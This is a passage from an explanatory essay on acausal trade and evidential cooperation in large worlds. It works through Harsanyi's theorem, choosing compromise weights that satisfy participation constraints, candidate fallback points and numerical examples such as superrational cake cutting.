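# Participation constraints and fallback points: which compromise weights leave every party to an acausal trade better off

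## What does Harsanyi's theorem say about the weights, and what does it leave open?

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot affect one another. They cannot communicate, and nobody can enforce an agreement, so each agent acts on what it infers about the others' decisions. Most writers on the subject have in mind agents in distant regions of a very large universe, who care about what happens elsewhere but can act only where they are. When such agents have different goals, all of them can often do better if each gives some weight to the others' goals. A common proposal is that every agent should maximise the sum of all the parties' utilities, each multiplied by a non-negative number called a compromise weight. The weights determine who gains from cooperating and by how much, and some weights leave a party worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

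The standard argument for a weighted sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It determines the form of the shared objective but barely constrains the weights.

### Cooperation without contact

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Suppose the other player is an exact copy, such as a program with the same source code. Neither copy can influence the other, but the two will choose alike, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. Causal decision theory in its usual form counts only the effects of an act, so it still recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility given that one performs it, which against a copy is cooperation.

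Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, extended this reasoning from copies to strangers. He starts from a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people who think alike each send in a letter. A "C" pays every other player $2, and a "D" pays the sender $5. If all send D, they get $5 each, and if all send C, they get $38 each. Oesterheld argues that agents across a large universe are in a similar position. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering may live where little suffering remains, and may have to choose between one more unit for that goal and a hundred units for other agents' goals. Elsewhere, an art lover lives among plenty of art and plenty of suffering. If the two think alike, the first agent's generosity is evidence that the second will be generous too.

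Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, calls this evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which is now the usual name. Acausal trade is broader and also includes agents who simulate one another to reach and enforce a deal. Treutlein doubts that there is a principled distinction between the two, because working out what a similar agent would do already resembles a negotiation.

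One assumption makes the mathematics much easier. Utilities are additively separable if each party's utility is a sum of separate contributions, one from each agent's actions:

uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = uᵢ₁(a₁) + uᵢ₂(a₂) + … + uᵢₙ(aₙ)

Here aⱼ is what agent j does and uᵢⱼ(aⱼ) is what this is worth to party i. The assumption would be very unrealistic for agents on Earth, since what my action does for you usually depends on what everyone else is doing. It is far more plausible between regions with no causal contact, though it can still fail. In Oesterheld's example, it fails for a party who wants at least one proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere and does not care about a second. It also fails for a party who cares about average happiness across the whole universe.

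*Acausal trade*, the opening post of a 2017 series by Stuart Armstrong, presents a toy model in which agents in separate rooms never meet and may not be sure that the others exist. Armstrong deliberately sets aside the problem of weights and counts a deal as fair if both sides get the same benefit, as measured by the utility functions they came with. This is a reasonable simplification for a first model, but it makes the fairness of a deal depend heavily on the units in which each side's utility is measured.

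### Units, zeros and the Pareto frontier

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, meaning the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates how these numbers are set with the example of a person who likes bananas best and coconuts least. If bananas have utility 1 and coconuts 0, the utility of a strawberry is the probability s at which this person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a lottery that gives a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise.

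Choosing different fruits for the ends of the scale would have changed the numbers but not the preferences. In general, one can multiply a utility function by any positive number and add any constant without changing any choices. So we can't compare five for Alice with three for Bob until someone has fixed both scales.

In an example from Treutlein, Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend on either party's goals. Each unit spent on Alice's goals yields her 1. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so an agent who spends r units on them produces √(2r) for him. If both spend only on themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16. Both can do better by spending some of their units on each other's goals, since Alice's first unit for Bob yields him 1.41, while Bob's last units yield him little and would each yield Alice 1. The Pareto frontier is the set of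 achievable outcomes at which neither can gain without the other losing.

### The theorem

Harsanyi's result has three premises. Each party ranks lotteries over outcomes by expected utility. The compromise ranking, which the parties will act on, also ranks lotteries by expected utility. And whenever every party likes lottery P at least as much as lottery Q, the compromise ranks P at least as high as Q. It follows that the compromise amounts to maximising

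λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

for some fixed, non-negative weights λ.

The signs of the weights depend on the strength of the third premise, the Pareto condition. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) set out several versions in *Aggregation for general populations without continuity or completeness*. If the compromise need only be indifferent where all the parties are indifferent, the weights may be negative. Harsanyi (1955) noted in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that ruling out negative weights takes an additional postulate. The version of the condition given above makes the weights non-negative. Making them strictly positive also requires the compromise to prefer P to Q whenever at least one party prefers P and none prefers Q.

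Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain why these premises force a sum, using almost no mathematics. In their example, Ann and Bob each value a coconut at 0, and the compromise assigns 0 to the outcome where both get coconuts. There are two possible coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are therefore indifferent between the tosses, so the compromise must be too.

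The compromise ranks lotteries by expected utility, so half the value of "apple and strawberry" must equal half the value of "apple for Ann alone" plus half the value of "strawberry for Bob alone". The value of the joint outcome is therefore the sum of the other two values. As long as Bob gets a coconut regardless, the compromise must rank lotteries as Ann does, so the value it puts on her fruit is a fixed multiple of her utility. That multiple is her weight, and Bob's weight arises in the same way.

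Harsanyi's theorem is robust. His own proof relied on implicit assumptions, which Border (1985) showed to be unnecessary in *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem*. McCarthy and colleagues extend the theorem to infinite populations, which matters if the universe is infinite. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that the theorem still holds approximately when the Pareto condition is slightly violated. If the compromise never violates the condition by more than some amount ε, its utility function lies within ε/2 of a weighted sum.

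The Pareto condition is also a weak assumption for acausal traders. As Oesterheld points out, accepting it commits an agent only to not giving up resources to switch from P to Q when everybody likes P at least as much. And if the parties' utilities are additively separable, their weighted sum is too, so each agent can maximise its own part of the sum without guessing what distant agents are doing. The second premise, that the group has an expected-utility ranking of its own, is more demanding. A group that picks outcomes by a bargaining rule may not have such a ranking, and then the theorem does not apply to it.

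### A different fact about weights

Such a group's chosen outcome still maximises some weighted sum, but this follows from the geometry of the achievable utilities, not from Harsanyi's theorem. If the set of achievable utility combinations, plotted with one axis per party, is convex (it has no dents), then at any point on the Pareto frontier there is a straight line (a plane, with three parties) that touches the set there and has the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives non-negative weights, and the point maximises the sum with those weights. Treutlein uses this fact to translate between outcomes and weights.

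This geometric fact differs from Harsanyi's theorem, although both end in a weighted sum. It concerns one outcome in one set of options, and the weights are found after the group has chosen that outcome. If the group had different options, the same bargaining rule might select a point with quite different weights, whereas Harsanyi's weights are the same for every lottery the parties could face.

The geometric fact also depends on the set being convex. Treutlein assumes this because agents can randomise between actions. Randomising is enough with additive separability, because each agent's own set of possible contributions is then convex, and the sum of convex sets is convex. Without additive separability, independent randomising can produce a set that isn't convex. For example, two people who want to meet but prefer different cafés cannot arrange to meet at each café with equal probability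 unless they both see the same coin flip.

### Why everyone needs the same weights

Suppose each agent maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities but gives extra weight to its own goals. Oesterheld argued, without a formal proof, that this wastes gains from trade, because agents who still maximise different things could always trade again. Treutlein proved this for the additively separable case.

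The waste arises when Alice and Bob use different weights. Suppose Alice counts a unit of Bob's utility as worth one of hers, while Bob counts it as worth three. Alice then spends half a unit on Bob's goals, which yields him 1, and Bob spends 4.5 units on them, which yields 3 more. Alice ends with 10 and Bob with 4. If both had used a weight of 2, each would have spent two units on Bob's goals. Bob would still have 4, but Alice would have 11, one unit more than when they disagreed.

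An agent who maximises a weighted sum chooses the point on its own frontier where the rate of exchange between the parties' utilities matches the ratio of the weights. If two agents choose points with different rates, one can shift a little towards Alice's goals and the other a little towards Bob's, in amounts that leave both Alice and Bob better off. By Treutlein's theorem, the joint outcome is on the Pareto frontier if all agents maximise the same sum with strictly positive weights. It is not on the frontier if the boundaries of what each agent can contribute are smooth and two agents use weights in different proportions. Doubling all of one agent's weights changes nothing.

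The smoothness assumption does not always hold. If an agent chooses among finitely many actions and lotteries over them, its frontier consists of flat pieces and corners, and at a corner a range of weights picks out the same action. Agents may then use slightly different weights without losing efficiency, as Treutlein acknowledges. So common weights are always sufficient for efficiency, but strictly necessary only on smooth frontiers.

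### What remains open

So the agents should share their weights. Which weights should they share? In the example every common weight on Bob's utility from just above 0 up to about 3.16 (with Alice's weight held at 1) leads to a different efficient outcome. Three of them, worked out from Treutlein's set-up, stand here beside what the two get on their own:

| Weight on Bob's utility | Alice gets | Bob gets |
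|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 10 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 14 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |

All three weights satisfy Harsanyi's premises and put the pair on the Pareto frontier. But Bob would have done better alone if the weight were 1, and Alice would have done better alone if it were 3.

Oesterheld remarks that the theorem even permits an agent to put positive weight on its own utility function and none on anyone else's. If everyone likes P at least as much as Q, then so do I, so a "compromise" that consists of my preferences alone meets the Pareto condition. The stronger condition, which requires every weight to be positive, hardly helps, because a weight of one in a billion satisfies it.

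The table includes a row for no compromise, a case the theorem leaves out. The utilities the parties get in that case are their fallback, or disagreement point. How to define this point for agents who never negotiate is disputed; here it is what Alice and Bob get when each pursues only their own goals. The participation constraint, which economists call individual rationality, requires a compromise to give each party at least its fallback utility. Weights are admissible if at least one outcome that maximises the weighted sum meets this requirement for every party.

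The participation constraint does not follow from Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose Bob subtracts 3.16 from all his utilities so that his fallback is zero. The weighted sum then drops by the same amount for every action, so the same action still ranks highest. Nascimento makes the general point that shifting or rescaling the parties' utilities leaves the class of weighted sums unchanged. A fallback can therefore affect the compromise only through the choice of weights.

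Dropping the weights and adding up the utilities does not help either. If Bob multiplies his utility function by 100, his preferences stay the same, but his influence on the sum becomes a hundred times greater. Oesterheld concludes that choosing a scale for each party is equivalent to choosing weights. One popular choice rescales every utility function so that its worst value is 0 and its best is 1, then counts them all equally. Oesterheld objects that if a millionaire and a beggar have different preferences, then with equal weights the millionaire dedicates half of her resources to the beggar's wishes and receives little in return.

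Suppose the millionaire has 100 units of resources and the beggar has 1, and an agent who spends r units on either party's goals produces √r utility for that party. On their own, they get 10 and 1. Both utilities can range from 0 to 11, so rescaling them to a common range gives them equal weights. Under equal weights each party gets about 7.8, which costs the millionaire more than a fifth of what she had on her own. With a weight of 0.3 on the beggar's utility and 1 on the millionaire's, each spends about a twelfth of their resources on the beggar's goals. They end with roughly 10.5 and 3.2, so both do better than on their own.

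Treutlein expects rational agents to stay out of a compromise that they expect to lose from, and in ECL their absence hurts other parties too. The beggar can't make the millionaire give him anything. He can only hope that his adopting equal weights is evidence that she adopts them too. But if she can see that equal weights would lower her utility by a fifth, his choice is very little evidence about hers, as Oesterheld argues about rules of this kind.

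## Which weights leave every party at least as well off as its fallback?

In the example of Alice and Bob, a weight of 1 on Bob's utility leaves Bob worse off than on his own, and a weight of 3 does the same to Alice. If Bob's utility has weight w and Alice's has weight 1, each of them spends w²/2 units on Bob's goals, so Bob gets 2w and Alice gets 15 − w². Bob needs at least 3.16 to match his fallback, so w must be at least 1.58. Alice needs at least 10, so w can be at most 2.24. The admissible weights are therefore those from 1.58 to 2.24.

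Like this one, the examples below use the selfish fallback, in which every agent pursues only its own goals.

### The admissible set

Let F be the set of utility combinations that the parties can achieve together, and let d = (d₁, …, dₙ) be the fallback. Given weights λ₁, …, λₙ, the compromise picks a combination x in F that makes

λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ

as large as possible. The weights are admissible if at least one such x has xᵢ ≥ dᵢ for every party i.

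With two parties, A and B, the condition can be drawn on a graph with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. Neither party loses at points above and to the right of the fallback. Each pair of weights corresponds to a family of parallel lines, and the weighted sum of utilities is constant along each line. The more weight A has, the steeper the lines. Sliding a line outwards until it just touches F gives the compromise. The weights are admissible if the line touches F at a point where neither party loses.

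Admissible weights always exist if F is convex, closed and bounded, and contains the fallback. At least one achievable outcome, the fallback itself, meets every participation constraint. Let x be the outcome with the largest unweighted sum of utilities among those that meet the constraints. No achievable outcome can be better than x for one party and at least as good for the rest, because it would also meet them and would have a larger sum. So x is on the Pareto frontier and, since F is convex, some weights select it. This last step uses the supporting hyperplane theorem, which the textbook chapter *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* calls geometrically obvious but some work to prove.

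Inadmissible weights divide the gains badly, leaving some party worse off than its fallback, but they never leave every party worse off. The compromise maximizes the weighted sum of the parties' utilities, and the fallback is one of the options, so the compromise's sum is at least as high as the fallback's. If one party with a positive weight does worse than its fallback, another must do better.

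The participation constraint also avoids the problem of units, because it compares each party's utility only with that party's own fallback.

Treutlein formally requires non-negative gains for everyone, but his reason for the constraint, that rational agents would otherwise stay out, calls for strictly positive gains. The difference matters at the edges of the admissible set.

### What happens when a party's weight rises

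A party never gets less when its own weight goes up. Suppose A's weight rises by δ while the other weights stay fixed, and the compromise moves from outcome x to outcome y. Then x scored at least as high as y under the old weights, and y scores at least as high as x under the new ones. The change added δ times A's utility to each outcome's score, so y must give A at least as much utility as x does.

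This argument doesn't need convexity or additive separability. It relies on an inequality: the outcome chosen with one set of weights scores at least as high, by those weights, as an outcome chosen with any other set. Marcet and Marimon (2009), in *Recursive Contracts*, list this among the standard facts about problems of this kind.

With two parties, raising the ratio of A's weight to B's never lowers A's payoff and never raises B's. The ratios that leave both parties at least as well off as their fallbacks therefore form an interval. A's constraint sets the lower end and B's sets the upper end.

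With three or more parties, raising one party's weight can help another. For example, if two parties have the same utility function, it makes no difference which one receives the extra weight. A party may therefore do as well as its fallback because someone else's weight went up, so the acceptable range for each weight depends on the other weights.

### Nine units against one

Suppose A controls 9 units of a resource and B controls 1, with the same square-root returns as in the example of the millionaire and the beggar. If A spends a units on its own goals and B spends b units on A's goals, their utilities are

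u_A = √a + √b

u_B = √(9 − a) + √(1 − b)

On its own, A gets √9 = 3 and B gets √1 = 1, so the fallback is (3, 1).

The squares of √a and √(9 − a) add up to 9, so A's possible contributions lie on a quarter circle of radius 3. B's lie on a quarter circle of radius 1. When both agents use the same weights, they choose points in the same direction from the centre, and the two contributions add up to a point on a quarter circle of radius 4. This is the Pareto frontier. If r is the ratio of A's weight to B's, then

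u_A = 4r/√(1 + r²)

u_B = 4/√(1 + r²)

and each agent spends a share r²/(1 + r²) of its resources on A's goals.

| Ratio of A's weight to B's | Share of resources spent on A's goals | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 90% | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 1.13 | 56% | 3 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 80% | 3.58 | 1.79 |
| 3.87 | 94% | 3.87 | 1 |
| 5 | 96% | 3.92 | 0.78 |

Equal weights give each party 2.83, which is less than A would get alone. The participation constraint allows ratios of A's weight to B's from 3/√7 (about 1.13) to √15 (about 3.87). Within that range, B can end up with anything from 1 to 2.65.

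The number of other parties also affects whether equal weights are admissible. Suppose several parties are like B, each with one unit. With two of them, equal weights give every party 2.89, which is still too little for A. With three, A gets exactly 3, and with four it gets 3.13. In the last case A spends four fifths of its resources on other parties' goals, but the four other agents each spend a fifth of a unit on A's goals. Under square-root returns, the first fraction of a unit that an agent spends on a goal is by far the most productive.

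### Correcting weights with multipliers

A group may favour equal weights for other reasons and want to depart from them only as far as the participation constraint requires. It can then maximise the equally weighted sum over the outcomes that meet the constraint. In the example, it would maximise u_A + u_B subject to u_A ≥ 3 and u_B ≥ 1.

Lagrange's method attaches a non-negative number, a multiplier, to each constraint and maximises

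u_A + u_B + μ_A(u_A − 3) + μ_B(u_B − 1)

Collecting the terms gives (1 + μ_A)u_A + (1 + μ_B)u_B minus a constant, so each multiplier adds to a party's weight. A multiplier is zero unless its constraint binds, meaning that the party gets exactly its fallback.

Here A's constraint binds and B's doesn't. The solution is the point on the quarter circle where A gets 3, which leaves B with √7, about 2.65. The weights that select this point are 1.13 for A and 1 for B, so μ_A is 0.13.

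The multiplier also measures how fast the best attainable sum would fall if the constraint became tighter. Raising A's fallback by 0.01 would lower the sum by about 0.0013. In this example, the constraint lowers the sum only slightly, from 5.66 to 5.65.

The correction stops as soon as A is no worse off than it would be alone, so B receives all the gains. Since A gains nothing by joining, a small doubt about the calculation could keep it out. To give A a reason to join, the group has to choose a weight further inside the interval than the one this method produces.

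The result can also depend on the group's starting weights. But the constraint limits what a party can gain by exaggerating its utilities. Suppose B multiplies its utility function by 100 and then proposes equal weights. Without the constraint, A would get 0.04, but with it the outcome is again 3 for A and 2.65 for B.

### Negishi weights and recursive contracts

Economists have long worked with weights that depend on what each party brings. In 1960 Takashi Negishi gave a new proof that perfectly competitive markets have an equilibrium. He showed that the market outcome maximises a weighted sum of the traders' utilities. Each trader's weight is inversely proportional to its marginal utility of income, the value to that trader of one more unit of income. Someone who is rich gains little from another unit and so has a large weight. Since nobody has to trade, everyone ends up at least as well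 off as if they had kept their own resources, so Negishi's weights are admissible when that is the fallback.

A and B cannot meet in a market, but both can calculate the outcome a market would produce. A's 9 units and B's single unit count as two different goods because they are used in different places. In equilibrium, a unit of B's scarcer good is worth three times as much as a unit of A's. A's total holdings are therefore worth three times as much as B's, so A ends up with three quarters of each good and B with a quarter. A gets 3.46 and B gets 2, so both gain. The corresponding weights, 1.73 for A and 1 for B, lie well inside the admissible interval.

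The best-known use of Negishi weights is in climate economics, where models add up the welfare of rich and poor regions. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, objects that the weights freeze the current distribution of income between regions. Without them, a model that maximises global welfare would recommend equalising incomes. The choice of weights is still debated in that field, and *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) examines how it changes the optimal price of carbon.

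A and B face a similar conflict. Equal weights would devote half of all resources to each party's goals, but any admissible weights devote at least 56% to A's. When the fallback is unequal, weights that leave every party at least as well off as it does preserve some of that inequality.

These weights also change when the fallback changes. Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026), in *Coase Meets Negishi*, show that different property rights, ranging from a right to pollute to a right to no pollution, justify different welfare weights in climate models. These rights determine what a region can insist on if there is no deal, as the fallback does here.

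Marcet and Marimon apply the multiplier method to agreements that run over many periods. In one of their examples, several partners share their risks and invest in a project that none could undertake alone. Each partner receives an income that varies over time, and can leave in any period to live on that income for good. A planner divides what the partnership produces, but in every period each partner must expect at least as much from staying as from leaving.

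After a good year, a partner may be tempted to leave. Its participation constraint then binds, and the planner adds that constraint's multiplier to the partner's weight. The increase is permanent, so the partner consumes more in that period and in many later ones. Suppose two partners each start with a weight of 1 and marginal utility is inversely proportional to consumption. They split 10 units evenly. If one partner's constraint then binds with a multiplier of 0.5, the weights become 1.5 and 1, and the split becomes 6 to 4. This split lasts until a constraint binds again.

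Marcet and Marimon (2019) describe the accumulated multipliers, which serve as the weights for the rest of the contract, as a summary of past commitments. Setting weights this way requires a planner who can see which parties are tempted to leave. Distant agents have no such planner and can't observe one another's temptations. Treutlein models their compromise as a single decision they commit to, so any correction to the weights has to be made once, in advance.

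### When returns are linear

With square-root returns, a small change in the weights leads to a small change in the outcome, but with linear returns it can lead to a large one. Suppose A still controls 9 units and B controls 1, but each unit yields 1 when spent on its owner's goals and 2 when spent on the other party's. The fallback is now (9, 1).

If the ratio of A's weight to B's is below 2, A gives everything away and ends up with at most 2. If the ratio is above 2, A keeps everything and B gives its only unit to A, which leaves B with nothing. Only a ratio of exactly 2 is admissible. At that ratio, a unit adds the same amount to the weighted sum whether A keeps it or gives it away, so any split of A's resources maximises the sum. Both parties do at least as well as on their own if A gives away between half a unit and two units.

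Oesterheld gives a three-player example he calls superrational cake cutting. The players think alike and may send each other cake, but they cannot communicate. There are two strawberry cakes and four vanilla cakes, and utility is proportional to the amount of cake.

| Player | Owns | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 | 2 | 3 |
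| 2 | 3 vanilla | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 strawberry | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To maximise a weighted sum, the players must give each cake to the player whose value for it, multiplied by their weight, is highest. Oesterheld notices that this nearly always leaves a third player with nothing, because unless two players tie, one gets all the strawberry cake and one gets all the vanilla. He concludes that no weights reliably produce gains for everyone in this game. He suspects that suitable weights exist when each player's expected utility changes continuously with the weights, which it doesn't here.

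His conclusion is right if "reliably" means "however the players resolve ties". If the players can resolve ties as needed, some weights are admissible, and one can find all of them. Player 1 needs vanilla cake, because both strawberry cakes together would give it only 2. Player 3 must therefore either tie with player 1 for vanilla or receive strawberry. If player 3 receives strawberry, it must tie with player 2, who would otherwise get no cake.

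The weights are listed in the order of the players. A tie for vanilla requires weights (1, t, 2) with t between 0.5 and 2. A tie for strawberry requires weights (s, 1, 4) with s between 2 and 4. These two line segments meet at (2, 1, 4), which has the same proportions as (1, 0.5, 2). All other weights leave someone below their fallback, so weights picked at random would almost certainly be inadmissible.

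### Ties

Admissible weights alone don't guarantee that every player does at least as well as its fallback. With weights (1, 1, 2), both strawberry cakes go to player 2, but the vanilla cakes may be split between players 1 and 3 in any proportion. To match its fallback, player 1 needs at least 1.5 vanilla cakes and player 3 needs at least 1. Players 1 and 2 own all the vanilla cakes and have to decide separately where to send them. If both send everything to player 1, the utilities are (8, 8, 0). If both send everything to player 3, they are (0, 8, 4). Both outcomes maximise the weighted sum, but the first leaves player 3 worse off than without a compromise, and the second leaves player 1 worse off.

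It would help if everyone split tied cakes evenly between the tied players. The weights (1, 1, 2) would then lead to (4, 8, 2), and all three players would gain. At the point where the segments meet, both flavours are tied and even splits give (4, 4, 3), which is also better for everyone. But under the weights (3, 1, 4), even splits give (8, 4, 1), and player 3 only matches its fallback.

Treutlein describes the same problem in a two-player game. Each player can contribute any pair of utilities that adds up to 1, and the fallback is (0, 0). If both contribute (0.5, 0.5), each gets 1. But if one contributes (2, −1) and the other (0.5, 0.5), the second player gets −0.5. He proves that such coordination failures cannot make the outcome inefficient under additive separability, but they can still leave a player below the fallback.

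He expects the problem to be rare in practice, because two agents' frontiers would need flat pieces with exactly the same slope, though he notes that he hasn't formalised this argument. In the cake example, the slopes match because players 1 and 2 both own vanilla cake, and a vanilla cake is worth 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 3 whoever sends it. The same would happen among distant agents who control interchangeable resources with roughly constant returns. Where returns are linear, the participation constraint can also leave only weights that produce a tie.

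Economists have met a related difficulty in recursive contracts. Marcet and Marimon assume that solutions are unique, and credit Matthias Messner and Nicola Pavoni with an example of what can go wrong without this assumption. *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets* points out that the original method fails if the Pareto frontier has flat parts, and extends it by tracking the result of a lottery at the end of each period. Marimon and Werner (2021) extend the theory to cases such as linear preferences. Parties to a contract can record the lottery's result and act on it later, but agents without contact have no shared record, so they would need to arrive at the same convention independently.

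### Averaging weights and averaging outcomes

The two segments in the cake example form a bent line, so an average of two admissible sets of weights can be inadmissible. The midpoint between the far ends of the segments, (1, 2, 2) and (4, 1, 4), is (2.5, 1.5, 3), which gives player 2 all the strawberry cake, player 1 all the vanilla, and player 3 nothing. The same happens with every other mixture of the two. Players who can't decide between two admissible sets of weights should therefore not average them.

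Averaging the outcomes is safer, because if two outcomes each meet every participation constraint, so does their average. If utilities are additively separable, the players can produce this average by each flipping their own fair coin to decide which of the two plans to follow. They still need to have the same two plans in mind, and the average may be inefficient.

An outcome can meet the constraints and still be inefficient. To show that all three players can gain, Oesterheld suggests giving player 1 one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 one strawberry cake, and player 3 two vanilla cakes. This yields utilities of (5, 4, 2), compared with (3, 3, 1) at the fallback. But player 1 prefers vanilla, and player 3 is indifferent between the two flavors. If they swap player 1's strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes, the utilities become (6, 4, 2). The weights (2, 1, 4) can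 select this improved division. No positive weights select the original, because the swap helps player 1 without hurting anyone else.

### When nobody can gain

Admissible weights can exist even if there is nothing to gain from cooperating. In the example of A and B with linear returns, suppose that a unit yields only 0.5 when its owner spends it on the other party's goals. Any ratio of weights between 0.5 and 2 is then admissible, including equal weights. With any of these ratios, the compromise is for both agents to spend their resources on their own goals, though at 0.5 and 2 one agent is indifferent. The fallback is already on the Pareto frontier, so the compromise changes nothing.

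When the frontiers are smooth, agents can usually improve on their fallbacks. Treutlein explains that an agent pursuing only its own goals can start helping others while giving up almost nothing, because its last bit of effort was achieving very little for itself. He credits the idea to Robin Hanson, who called it marginal charity. If each agent can help the other in this way, both can gain, though the gains may be tiny if the frontiers bend sharply near the fallback.

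Checking each pair of parties for gains can miss a deal that benefits all of them. Suppose three agents in a circle have one unit each. Each can use its unit to produce 1 for itself or 2 for the next agent, but can do nothing for the third. No two agents can make a deal that benefits both, because only one of them can help the other. But if all three help the next agent, each gets 2 instead of 1, and equal weights select this outcome.

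The case is harder when one party has nothing to offer. Suppose A controls all 9 units and B none, with square-root returns as before. The fallback is (3, 0), and A can only lose by helping B. Square-root returns are so steep near zero that any positive weight on B's utility would make A spend something on B's goals. The only admissible weight for B is therefore zero, which conflicts with the stronger version of the Pareto condition, since that version requires every weight to be positive.

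The multiplier method also fails here. Starting from equal weights, the constraint forces the outcome (3, 0), but no finite increase in A's weight would select it. Marcet and Marimon exclude such cases by assuming that some plan satisfies every constraint strictly, which for a participation constraint means that everyone can gain at once.

Treutlein makes a similar assumption and argues that it is not very restrictive. Parties who cannot gain have no reason to take part, so he sets them aside. For each of the others, there is some outcome in which that party gains and nobody falls below their fallback. The average of these outcomes makes all the remaining parties better off.

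## What is the fallback of an agent that cannot communicate with its partners?

In ordinary bargaining, the fallback is what happens if the talks fail. If a buyer and a seller can't agree on a price, for example, the buyer keeps the money and the seller keeps the goods. Agents without contact hold no talks that could fail. Each privately chooses a compromise based on its beliefs about the others, and Treutlein concedes that it is unclear what the non-compromise outcome should be in that case. He still treats the problem as one of bargaining, because the agents must settle on one of many possible compromises and might all independently think of one that follows from plausible principles.

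Correlation adds another difficulty. If an agent cooperates because its partners decide as it does, then by refusing it learns that they have probably refused too. It therefore can't assume that everyone else will carry on as before, as a buyer can when walking away from one seller.

Oesterheld faces this question when he asks how to give every party the same gain. The simplest measure of a party's gain is its expected utility if everyone adopts the compromise, minus its expected utility if nobody does. But he doubts that "nobody does" is the right comparison and suggests two others, without choosing among the three. One is between the party's expected utility if it cooperates and if it defects, and the other is between its expected utility under the full compromise and under a compromise among everyone else. Game theory offers a fourth candidate for the fallback, the most a party can guarantee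 itself.

Each candidate fallback is what a party would get if it refused the trade, under different assumptions about what the other parties would do.

### If nobody cooperates

The selfish fallback assumes that if one party refuses, nobody cooperates. Treutlein considers it a natural choice because agents would plausibly behave this way if they saw no connection between their decisions. Under additive separability, distant agents' actions don't affect which of an agent's own actions best serves its goals, so the agent can ignore them and do whatever serves those goals best where it is.

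Treutlein proves that the selfish fallback is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which no party could do better by changing its own action while the others' actions stayed fixed. The exception is when an agent has two actions that serve its own goals equally well but affect other parties differently. Otherwise, anyone who knows the parties' goals and resources can calculate the fallback without guessing their strategies.

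Without additive separability, there may be several equilibria. The two people who want to meet but prefer different cafés have an equilibrium at each café, and each would like the fallback to be the equilibrium at their own favourite.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that one refusal ends all cooperation. This is true with two parties, but if there are three or more, the others might still cooperate.

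### The most a party can guarantee itself

A party's security level is the highest utility it can guarantee itself, whatever the others do. Calculating it doesn't require predicting anyone's behaviour, and a party has no reason to accept less. Under additive separability, it is the best contribution the party can make to its own goals plus the worst contributions the others could make to them. It is therefore never higher than the selfish fallback, in which the others' contributions are whatever results from pursuing their own goals.

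In the example where A has 9 units and B has 1, the security levels and the selfish fallback are both (3, 1). The worst B can do for A is nothing, and B also does nothing for A when it pursues only its own goals.

Suppose that agents could also use their resources to undo each other's goals, again with square-root returns. B could lower A's utility by 1, and A could lower B's by 3. The selfish fallback is still (3, 1), because harming the other party doesn't advance an agent's own goals. But the security levels fall to 2 for A and −2 for B. If these were the fallback, A would have to accept any ratio of its weight to B's above 0.58, including equal weights, which give it 2.83. B would have to accept any ratio, even one that leaves it with almost nothing.

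The security level can admit compromises that are worse for a party than no cooperation, because it allows for harm that nobody has a reason to do, except perhaps as a threat. It also leaves out incidental benefits. If B's work on its own goals happens to help A, A's selfish fallback includes that help, but A's security level doesn't, because B could stop.

### If the others cooperate without it

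Oesterheld's second alternative removes one party from the group of cooperators. The others keep cooperating and maximise a weighted sum that leaves out that party's utility. He compares this to voting power, which measures how much difference a voter makes to the result.

Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, gives an example in which this changes the fallback a great deal. Each of three players has a button:

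| Player who presses | i | j | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | −$1 | +$3 | −$1 |
| j | +$3 | −$1 | −$1 |
| k | +$1 | +$1 | −$1 |

The players can also send each other money. If nobody cooperates, they all get nothing. If only i and j press their buttons, each of them gains $2 and k loses $2. If all three press, i and j gain $3 each and k loses $3, so the group has $3 to share.

Under the selfish fallback, k is entitled to at least $0. But i and j can make $2 each without k, and $3 isn't enough to give them that and also spare k a loss. Finnveden thinks it more likely that i and j would cooperate with each other and leave k out. In that case, k's fallback is a loss of $2. k might then press its own button, hoping this is evidence that i and j will send it some money, and lose only $1.50. Finnveden isn't sure that k could reasonably believe this.

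Treutlein finds a similar problem in his own example and takes it as a strong argument against the selfish fallback. He suggests replacing it with one that accounts for the worst a party could suffer when others make efficient compromises among themselves.

It is harder to see how the others could exclude a party whose refusal they can't observe. Agents that simulate one another might predict the refusal. But agents that know only what kinds of agents exist can't exclude an individual. At most, they can exclude a kind they expect to refuse.

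### Free riding

If the others can't exclude individuals, an agent may be tempted to let them cooperate without joining in. Oesterheld points out that an agent may gain nothing by joining if it knows that another agent with the same utility function already takes part.

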